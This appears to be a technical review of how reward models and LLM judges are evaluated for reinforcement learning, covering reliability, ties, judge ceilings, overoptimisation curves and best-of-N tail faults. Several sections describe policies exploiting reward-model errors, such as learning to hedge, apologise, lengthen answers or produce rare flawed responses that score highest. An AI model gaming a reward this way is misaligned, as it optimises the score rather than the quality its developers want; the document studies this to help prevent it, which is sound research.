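If quality is normally distributed, pairwise accuracy is ½ + arcsin(√ρ)/π, which is the earlier arctangent formula in another form. A developer achieves a fraction √ρ of the possible best-of-N gain. The table shows results for two policies scored by the same reward model, with s = 1 and τ = 0.5.

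| Variance of quality | Reward variance | Reliability | Pairwise accuracy | Share of possible best-of-N gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 68% | 0.53 |

The information is 4 in both rows, so accuracy falls only because the responses are more alike, as in the earlier comparison of a benchmark with a single policy. To get back to 85% on the more similar responses, a developer would need a reward model with ten times the information, which means cutting τ from 0.5 to 0.16.

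Policies with little spread, such as the stronger generators that Malik and colleagues rejected for their best-of-16 test, are common. *CogEvol* (2026), a report on models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching, describes what may be the same problem during training. The team restricted its training prompts to a single source to reduce noise. The eight responses in each GRPO group then received similar scores, the advantages shrank towards zero, and within 200 steps the policy was worse than before reinforcement learning.

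### When training moves the policy out of range

A straight line can describe a reward model only over a limited range of quality. Above some level, scores often flatten out. If the average score is a curve f(q), the information is f′(q)²/τ², so it falls as the curve flattens.

Suppose f(q) = 4σ(q), where σ is the logistic function, and τ = 0.5. The slope is 1 at q = 0 and falls on either side, so the information peaks at q = 0, with a value of 4, and is almost zero by q = 4. At the start of training, the quality of the policy's responses is also centred at q = 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. As the policy improves, this distribution shifts to higher q, while the information curve stays in place.

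| Policy's average quality | Information there | Standard error | Reward variance | Reliability | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 2.8 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 56% |

The last three columns treat the curve as straight around the policy's average. By the last row the information has dropped by 97%, but the reward variance has only halved, and nearly all of the remaining variance is error. A developer who monitored reward variance would therefore underestimate the loss of information. Accuracy measured on the starting policy's responses would still be 75%. This may be one reason Wen and colleagues found that pairs of top and middling responses predicted PPO results best.

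Judges that give whole-number ratings have an information curve as well. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) gives the formula for the graded response model. In the notation used here, it is

$$I(q) = a^2 \sum_k \frac{(w_k - w_{k+1})^2}{P(Y = k \mid q)}, \qquad w_k = P(Y \ge k \mid q)\,P(Y < k \mid q).$$

For the four-level judge from the section on item response theory, with a = 1.5 and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5, information falls from 0.67 at q = 0 to 0.19 at q = 3 and 0.05 at q = 4, because an excellent response and an even better one both get a 4 almost every time.

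CogEvol reports this kind of ceiling in its own judge, a model that rates screenshots and content from 1 to 5. The original judge prompts didn't describe what an ordinary or a good page looks like, so scores clustered near the top. For the larger of two untrained models, 91% of 500 pages got the maximum for scientific correctness, and the average was 4.88. With a concrete description of each grade added to the prompts, the average fell to 3.54, and only 3% of pages got the maximum.

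The team compared both versions of the judge with human ratings of 128 pages, since lower scores alone wouldn't make a judge better. The rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.672 to 0.741, which suggests that the new scores separate pages by quality and aren't just lower. But the pages came from eight prompts and two models of very different strength, so part of the correlation reflects how easy it is to tell the weak model's pages from the strong one's. GRPO doesn't make that comparison, because it compares only pages that one policy wrote for one prompt. The report also doesn't include a training run in which only the judge prompts changed.

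### Equal variance, different information

Multiplying all scores by a constant multiplies s and τ equally and leaves the information unchanged, so information can't be used to detect scores that are too close together. A reward model with s = 0.01 and no error has infinite information. But it resembles an accurate teacher with compressed scores, and Razin and colleagues proved that the training objective is nearly flat for such a teacher.

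The known solution for training with a KL penalty, in which the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), makes the difference between variance and information exact. If quality and error are both normal, and each response keeps the same error throughout training, the optimal policy's average quality is higher than the reference policy's by

$$\frac{s\,\sigma_q^2}{\beta}, \qquad \text{at a KL divergence of} \qquad \frac{s^2\sigma_q^2 + \tau^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

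Combining the two gives a quality gain of σ_q·√(2ρ·KL) at a given KL divergence. Reward variance determines how far the policy moves at a given β, and reliability determines how much quality it gains over that distance. The table compares three reward models on a policy whose quality has a variance of 1.

| Slope s | Noise τ | Reward variance | Information | Pairwise accuracy | Quality gain at β = 1 | Quality gain at a KL of 0.5 |
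|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4 | 85% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 65% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | infinite | 100% | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The first two reward models have equal variance, but the second produces only half the gain in quality. The third is the best in principle, but a developer would have to lower β to 0.01 to see its advantage, and would also need to rescale the scores or train for a long time. The developer needs both the variance, to know whether the scores can move the policy, and the information, to know how closely the policy's movement will follow quality.

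The CogEvol training procedure contains an extreme example of variance without information. When all eight slides in a group receive the same judge score, their GRPO advantages are all zero. The procedure then adds a random jitter of up to 0.03 to the advantages to keep the gradient from vanishing. This creates variance that is unrelated to which slide is better.

If a grader only passes or fails answers, and q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the slope is the pass rate among correct answers minus the pass rate among wrong ones. This difference is called Youden's index. A grader that passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has an index of 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with such graders and finds that the sign of the index determines the direction of learning. When the index is positive, the policy moves towards correct answers, though noise limits how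 fast. When it is negative, the policy moves away from them, and when it is zero, the policy drifts.

### Errors the policy can learn

The symbol τ covers two kinds of error that affect training differently. A judge that samples its verdict may give the same response a 3 one time and a 4 another. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that independent errors with an average of zero leave the REINFORCE gradient correct on average, but they make each update less precise. A developer can reduce their effect by sampling more responses or scoring each response several times.

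RAGEN-2 (Wang and colleagues) also proves an upper limit on the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio for one prompt. With n responses, and if all of τ is random in this sense, the limit is √(n/(1 − ρ)), so it rises with reliability. The limit is loose, because for a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality it is still √n, while the true ratio is zero.

A deterministic reward model, by contrast, makes the same error every time it scores a given response. If it overrates hedged language, it does so in every batch, and the policy can learn to hedge. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study such errors in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They use the same straight-line model, except that quality comes in whole steps, so many responses to a prompt can be equally good. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives equally good responses different scores.

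One prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, which had several because the tournament includes doubles. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the men's doubles champion Robert Farah −19.3, although both answers are correct. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

Accuracy on pairs with one better response can't detect oversensitivity. If the errors are spread evenly over a range exactly one quality step wide, a worse response never outscores a better one, so the accuracy is 100%, and s²/τ² is 12. But equally good responses get scores more than a tenth of a step apart 81% of the time. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore report two numbers, each with a tolerance below which a gap counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the better response scores higher by more than the tolerance, and specificity is the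 share of equal pairs that tie.

For the same reason, they object to reward variance as a goal. Variance is useful between responses of different quality but harmful between equally good ones. In the straight-line model, these two parts of the reward variance are s²σ_q² and τ², and reliability depends on their relative size.

They address this by grouping responses with similar scores. They score each response four more times with 2% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then merge responses whose scores are probably within a chosen distance of each other and replace each score with its group's rank. The procedure made GRPO about 15% slower. Grouping can't add information about quality, so if it helps, it does so by removing score differences that the policy would otherwise exploit.

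In a controlled test, reward models were trained on pairs that mostly favored following instructions correctly, with 10% or 20% favoring hedging words such as "possibly". With raw scores and the 20% mixture, the policy came to hedge constantly and followed instructions less well. With grouped scores, it hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions.

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models, two KL coefficients (β) and three random seeds. Across three tests of mathematics and instruction following, grouped scores beat raw ones by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses. Much of the benefit came from avoiding collapsed runs. With ArmoRM and β = 0.05, the average on the MATH test was 20.8 with raw scores and 45.1 with grouped ones, but the model had scored 47.2 before training.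 Large standard deviations partly explain the absence of significant losses. With Skywork V2 and β = 0.05, the MATH average was 51.6 with raw scores but 33.4 with grouped ones, because one of the three grouped runs failed. This drop was not significant because the standard deviation was 28.3.

### How RewardBench 2 scores ties

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2, whose prompts have several correct answers each, tests directly for oversensitivity. Ranking all the correct answers above the wrong ones (the accuracy condition) has a weight of 0.6. The other 0.4 depends on the margin condition:

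$$\min(\text{correct}) - \max(\text{wrong}) > \max(\text{correct}) - \min(\text{correct}).$$

Suppose a reward model gives three correct answers 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4, and the best wrong answer 1.5. The margin of 0.9 exceeds the spread of 0.6, so the model meets both conditions. If the first answer scored 4.0 instead, the spread would be 1.6 and the model would fail the margin condition, even though every correct answer would still score higher than every wrong one.

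Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't affect the margin condition, so the condition is a rough test of s against τ at two known levels of quality. It is harder to meet when there are more correct answers, because it uses the highest and lowest scores. With normal errors, the expected spread is 1.1τ for two correct answers and 2.7τ for seven, as with the colours of the rainbow.

Viswanathan and colleagues found that Skywork V1 met the accuracy condition on 99% of the prompts but the margin condition on only 52%. Its weighted Ties score of 80.2 largely hides this difference. Ties is one of six domains, so the margin condition makes up only a fifteenth of the benchmark's overall score. Viswanathan and colleagues also point out that the benchmark doesn't penalize a spread just below the margin, although a policy could still learn from it.

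### Rubric verdicts as test items

Some developers score a response against a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one, and use the total points as the reward. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat each criterion as a test item with its own difficulty and discrimination. A small network predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. Their reward is the quality q that best explains the pattern of verdicts, given a normal prior for q.

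They use the cumulative normal distribution for the item curve instead of the logistic function, which lets difficulty affect the order of the rewards. With the logistic function, that order depends only on the discriminations of the criteria met. For example, if three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all have a discrimination of 1, and the prior is standard normal, a response that fails only the hardest criterion gets a reward of 0.34, while one that fails only the easiest gets 0.25. An ordinary rubric would give both responses two points out of three.

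Their main theorem generalises the ratio s²/τ². For any way of turning verdicts into a single number T, they consider

$$\frac{\big(\tfrac{d}{dq}\,\mathbb{E}[T \mid q]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(T \mid q)} \le \sum_j I_j(q),$$

where I_j is the Fisher information of criterion j. Reaching the limit requires weights that change with q as soon as two criteria have different parameters. So no fixed set of points is best for both a weak policy and a strong one.

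Training Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on four sets of prompts raised the average share of criteria met from 71.0% to 73.4% when the reward was rubric points, and to 75.1% when it was inferred quality. GPT-5.5 judged the criteria. The gains over rubric points were larger on hard criteria in medicine and science, at 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points. But inferred quality did 0.2 percentage points worse than rubric points with Qwen3.5-2B, and only 0.1 better with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had a single training run, and the reported confidence intervals leave out variation between runs, so the evidence for a better policy is weak. The outcome is also measured with rubric criteria, so any flaw in the criteria affects both the training and the result.

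Estimating the discriminations barely improved predictions of verdicts. When Yazdani and colleagues predicted each verdict from a response's other verdicts, the AUC was 79.5% with estimated discriminations and 79.4% with all of them set to 1. Most of the useful variation between criteria was in their difficulty.

Information was more clearly useful for reducing the amount of judging. At each step, the judge is given the criterion with the highest total information at the group's current quality estimates, as in an adaptive exam. Judging half of the criteria this way produced a policy that scored within 0.1 points of the one trained on all of them, and cut median judging time by about 49%. Choosing half of the criteria at random lowered the score for ordinary GRPO by 2.3 points.

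The inferred rewards separate many responses that have equal point totals, reducing the number of tied pairs by 2% to 58% depending on the dataset and policy. Yazdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, but Viswanathan and colleagues would ask whether the tied responses were equally good. Which view is right depends on the errors in the verdicts. When Yazdani and colleagues added errors to a subset of the criteria, the inferred quality stayed closer to the result without those errors than a plain count of criteria did, but the plain count was slightly better when they made the judge more lenient towards responses of a certain length.

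### Whose quality the scores measure

Any estimate of q that comes from a judge's own scores may capture something other than quality. If a judge consistently favours long answers, a model fitted to its scores will treat length as part of q, and the judge will appear precise because it measures length well. Reliability calculated this way shows how consistent the judge's scores are, but not whether they measure quality.

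*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) fitted the graded response model to the ratings of seven language-model judges. It treated the responses as test-takers and four versions of the judge's prompt as items: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. It first checked whether each judge was consistent, then compared the judge with human raters.

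Their consistency measure is how much the spread of inferred quality within each rating varies between prompt versions, and they accept a variation of up to 10%. For reliability they use

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q) + \text{average squared uncertainty of } \hat q},$$

where q̂ is the estimated quality, and they accept values of 0.7 or more. No judge passed on every criterion. For the helpfulness of chatbot responses, reliability ranged from 0.64 to 0.86, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o passed both tests. For the coherence of the same responses, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, so all seven failed.

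More detailed instructions made the judges more consistent between prompt versions but hardly improved their reliability. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one helped more, raising reliability for the naturalness of dialogue from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. A seven-point scale gave no consistent further gain.

To compare the judges with people, Choi and colleagues measured breadth, the gap in inferred quality between the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses. Nearly all the judges had a larger breadth than the human raters. The ratio of judge to human breadth was between 1.6 and 1.9 for helpfulness and reached 4.4 for the visual quality of generated images. Choi and colleagues conclude that judges exaggerate differences in quality, but a difference in how people and judges use the rating scale could produce a similar result. For example, a rater who gives the top and bottom ratings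 only to the best and worst 5% of responses has a breadth of about 3.9 standard deviations, while a rater who ranks the responses identically but gives each extreme rating to a quarter of them has a breadth of 2.3.

The image results support the objection most strongly. The judges' reliability on images was between 0.80 and 0.96, the highest in the study, but their ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings. For text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5. Choi and colleagues call the image result a validity gap, meaning that the judges may measure something other than what people mean by quality.

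Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found a similar discrepancy in ratings of 1,600 news summaries. They fitted a Rasch model with extra terms for each rater's strictness and each rating criterion, separately for eight human raters and 17 open language models. The quality estimates had a reliability of 0.86 for the humans and 0.95 for the models, but the two sets correlated at only 0.37. Correcting for imperfect reliability raises the correlation to about 0.41, so measurement noise explains very little of the disagreement. The three expert raters agreed much better with the seven language models that had at least 7 billion parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

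To see where the ratings were erratic, they also averaged the distance between the actual ratings and the fitted model's predictions for each summary and criterion. The averages for people and for language models had a correlation of just 0.145. By this measure, factual consistency was harder for the language models to judge, and coherence was harder for the people. Averages over eight people are noisy, which lowers the correlation, but the pattern suggests that a single τ is too simple. A judge's error can be small on one criterion and large on another, and the cases that people find difficult are a poor guide to where it will be large.

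CogEvol's first reward for interactive pages relied on screenshots, so it could not measure whether a game was playable, however consistent the ratings were. A policy trained with this reward scored 18.8 on games when an automated browser operated the controls. A policy trained with the browser test as part of the reward scored 57.6.

A developer therefore needs labels from outside the judge to give q its meaning. With checkable answers, the developer can set q to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, take s as the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers to the same prompt, and take τ as the standard deviation of scores within each group. If the difference is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1, the information is 0.64. The reliability is then 0.14 for a policy that answers correctly half the time and 0.03 for one that answers correctly 95% of the time.

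Human ratings can serve the same purpose for open-ended tasks, but they also contain errors. If only half of the variance in the ratings reflects quality, a simple regression of scores on ratings will estimate s at half its true value, and the rest will appear as noise. The labels also have to cover the current policy's responses, so a developer needs new ones as the policy improves.

There is little evidence on how well this ratio of signal to noise predicts the trained policy's quality. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large language models, describes a related measure. The developers had a judge score each response several times, then compared how much scores varied between responses with how much they varied for the same response. The ratio predicted whether a reward would rise during training, although the developers call it an imperfect diagnostic on its own.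 A judge with a fixed bias towards length would do well on such a measure, and its reward could rise only because the policy wrote longer answers. A proper test would estimate s and τ from independent labels for a range of reward models, train a policy with each, and grade the policies by a standard that came from none of those models.

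## Why harder optimisation changes which measure matters

Pairwise accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs of responses. Optimisation moves the policy towards the responses with the highest scores, which are rare at first and so contribute little to that average. The harder a developer optimises, the more the result depends on whether those responses are good.

### A fault in one response in a hundred

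Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of a policy's responses perfectly but scores the other 1%, which are the worst, above all the rest. A single phrase could cause this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly except for the worst 1%, which it scores above all the others. Two random responses include exactly one of these flawed responses 1.98% of the time, so the fault lowers pairwise accuracy from 100% to about 98%. (If the flawed responses were of middling quality, half of those pairs would still be in the right order, and accuracy would be about 99%.) But best-of-N returns a flawed response whenever the N samples contain one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N.

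The table compares this reward model with one that has only 80% accuracy but whose errors are independent normal noise, as in the noise model of Wen and colleagues. Quality ranges from 0 to 1, with ordinary responses spread evenly over the range and flawed ones at 0.

| N | KL distance (nats) | Chance of a flawed winner | Average quality, rare fault (98% accurate) | Average quality, random noise (80% accurate) |
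|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.97 |

The more accurate reward model is better at N = 4 and far worse at N = 256. The average quality of the responses it selects peaks at 0.82, when N is 9 or 10. A policy that wrote only the flawed responses would have a KL divergence from its starting point of ln 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), about the same as best-of-256.

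*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If two reward models differ only in the quality of the fraction δ of responses they score highest, their best-of-N results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N on a quality scale from 0 to 1. A fault confined to the top 1% therefore makes little difference until N approaches 100.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of gold reward in 2022, and their curves became the standard description of overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted

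$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \kappa d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \kappa \log d),$$

where R is the gain in gold reward, and α and κ are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. Under best-of-N, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2κ), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The other formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't describe the very start of training.

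Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Under reinforcement learning, reward models of different sizes could share one value of α and differ only in κ, which was smaller for larger models. The policies trained against them should therefore diverge more as training continues, but their ranking should stay the same.

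The study also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. Like accuracy, validation loss is an average over ordinary pairs, so such averages may predict fairly well how reward models withstand optimisation when they share an architecture and a source of labels. But in the flipped-label experiment, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to different amounts of overoptimisation.

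Other papers describe the same rise and fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that true performance improves at first and then often declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. With win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

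More recent work tries to explain where the peak lies. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored wrong one. At N = 2 this is an ordinary pairwise comparison. At large N, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. If both are normal and wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger spread, best-of-N first improves and then declines, and the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

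$$N^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Take a mean gap of 1 and σ_c = 1. With σ_w = 1.3, a correct answer outscores a wrong one 73% of the time, and N* is about 260. With σ_w = 1.5, the figure is 71%, and N* is about 7. A difference of two points in accuracy accompanies a 35-fold difference in how far a developer can safely go.

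Real reward models seem to fail this way less often than the theory allows. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, using 32 machine-checked responses per prompt from Frick and colleagues' benchmark. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, all involving writing code, the top-scored eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. With Eurus-RM-7B, selection worked best at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points worse by N = 32. With three other reward models, any selection did harm, with losses of 8 to 17 points.

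Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as a statistic computed from the top-scored responses at predicting where a lower N would help (AUC of 0.972 against 0.983). But with 32 samples, a fault found in 1% of responses has only a 28% chance of appearing, so the experiment could mostly detect common faults, which also lower accuracy. In a separate test with 256 responses per problem, four reward models that saw both question and answer showed no clear decline on two mathematics datasets.

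### Which benchmarks track overoptimisation

Hard optimisation may call for different test pairs rather than a different statistic. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building an accuracy benchmark for mathematics. They used 14 public reward models to select from up to 1,024 answers per problem, fitted Gao's best-of-N curve to the results, and defined the degree of overoptimisation as

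$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^{k} |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{k} f(x)\,dx}.$$

x is the square root of the KL divergence, and k is the largest distance tested. The curve f shows the true quality achieved by selecting with the gold standard, and g shows the true quality achieved by selecting with the reward model under test. A γ of 0 means the reward model does as well as the gold standard at every distance.

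Measuring γ took more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so the researchers looked for benchmarks that need less computation and correlate with γ. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that each benchmark's scores account for, with correctness as the gold standard and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Scoring rule | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
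| 1, written by a person | 1, from GPT-4 before RLHF | Right order | 0.03 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from GPT-4 before RLHF | Right order | 0.18 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a random model | Right order | 0.82 |
| 1 in three styles, from GPT-4o | 1 in three styles, from GPT-4o | Average over nine pairs | 0.41 |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | Average over nine pairs | 0.89 |
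| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | Every correct answer above every wrong one | 0.94 |

The first row follows the mathematics items in the original RewardBench. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often pick the correct solution by style or length. The best designs removed these clues and used several answers from different models. Changing the style of a single answer added little variety and helped much less.

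Despite its name, γ measures more than decline. If g rises steadily at half the rate of f, γ is 0.5, even though more optimisation always helps. γ is close to the best-of-N regret averaged over many values of N, so its strong relation to best-of-64 results is unsurprising. Its relation to PPO results, with an r² above 0.7, is more informative.

One benchmark had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but 0.74 with PPO results, while another design exceeded 0.83 with PPO results. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law and advise against designing benchmarks only to match γ. However, they ran PPO with ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

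### A bias that average accuracy may hide

Better test pairs still can't reveal a fault that none of them covers. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) checked whether models with higher RewardBench scores show less social bias. They compared 24 models, of which 13 were dedicated reward models and 11 were policies trained with DPO. One test, StereoSet, pairs a stereotypical continuation of a text with an anti-stereotypical one.

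RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics. For avoiding stereotypes, the correlation was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 (not statistically significant) for gender. The correlation between RewardBench score and the size of gender bias was −0.09 on WinoGender, a separate test that changes only the pronouns in a sentence. Picking the highest-scoring model would therefore give a developer no assurance about gender bias.

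Averaging across categories can hide bias even within a bias test. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B chose the stereotype in 51% of all StereoSet pairs, which looks neutral, but it did so in 64% of gender pairs and 43% of race pairs. The results also depend on the wording of the prompt, and the correlations for race and religion mostly reflect differences between families of base models.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez trained no policies, so their study doesn't show that optimisation amplifies these biases. That would depend on how often the policy has a choice between such continuations and on how large the score gap is. A mild preference that rarely comes up may never matter, but if it did, a benchmark average wouldn't show it.

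### Short and long training

Early in training, the policy learns mostly from responses it already writes often, so the reward model's accuracy on those responses and the variance of the scores it gives them should both matter, as the first epoch of the Pythia experiment suggested.

Errors on rare responses should matter little at this stage. Shang and colleagues prove this for their simplified setting. Suppose the reward model is wrong only on a set of responses with a total starting probability of at most

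$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where Δ is the largest error and B the largest length of a response's feature vector. Then, up to training time T, the probability of any set of responses differs by at most ε from what training on the gold reward would give. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with T, so the guarantee is useful for short runs and soon becomes worthless for long ones. In their experiments with 13 reward models, giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently improve predictions of the policy's gain.

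Later, the order of the best responses should matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate the effect of misordering different parts of the quality range under a KL penalty. Take one reward model that reverses the order of the better half of responses and another that reverses the worse half. Both have an accuracy of 75%. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, their formula gives these averages for the optimal policy:

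| β | KL distance (nats) | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

The two reward models are almost equally good at the smallest distance, but at the largest, one is nearly perfect and the other is barely better than no training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics. GPT-4.1 improved the rubrics by comparing pairs of answers from either a good model or a stronger one. Rubrics improved with the stronger model's answers were more accurate on high-quality pairs (45.8% against 42.2%, counting ties as errors) and slightly less accurate on low-quality pairs (66.7% against 67.9%). Policies trained with them were better in all three domains. On general prompts, the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent was 36.8%, compared with 33.5%. In longer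 runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early, then declined quickly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer.

This is the most direct evidence that accuracy on high-quality pairs matters, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the stronger model's rubrics were also more accurate on average across both kinds of pair. The most varied set of rubrics trained the best policies, even though another set was more accurate on high-quality pairs (49.2% against 47.9%).

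The role of reward variance also changes. Suppose a reward model scores flawed responses 2 points above all others, which it scores equally. This error adds about 0.04 to the variance when 1% of responses are flawed, and 1 when half are. High variance late in training may therefore mean that the policy is learning to produce flawed responses. None of these studies tracked variance, accuracy and top-range errors for the same reward models from early to late training, so the claim that their importance changes rests on separate experiments and on theory.

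### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers usually limit optimisation. If a KL penalty or early stopping keeps the policy near its starting point, average accuracy could remain a fair guide. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that shows when this works. A policy writes three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response, which is also the rarest, has the highest score.

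With β = 0.05, the optimal policy writes the worst response only 5% of the time, and average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86. The worst response becomes more likely than the best one only when β falls below about 0.006. But if the worst response scored 0.84 instead of 0.64, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 would write it 76% of the time. The penalty therefore protects against small scoring errors but not large ones, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases because the order of the scores is the same.

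Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the gold reward to rise and then fall, so a distance that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

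The developer still has to decide where to stop, which requires evidence about true quality near that point. Gui and colleagues chose a maximum N using half of their labelled data and tested it on the other half. In the six combinations with faulty top scores, the limit raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 samples. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labels. It splits the scores into two normal distributions and assumes the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers. That assumption fails when the highest-scored group is the flawed one, as in the first example.

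A small KL figure in a training log can also be misleading. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the reward rose, yet the logged KL divergence was only 0.007. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small between whole responses could change accuracy on the same prompts by at most about 6 percentage points. The logged figure is therefore more likely an average per token, in which case the divergence from the starting policy over a 300-token response would be about 2 nats.
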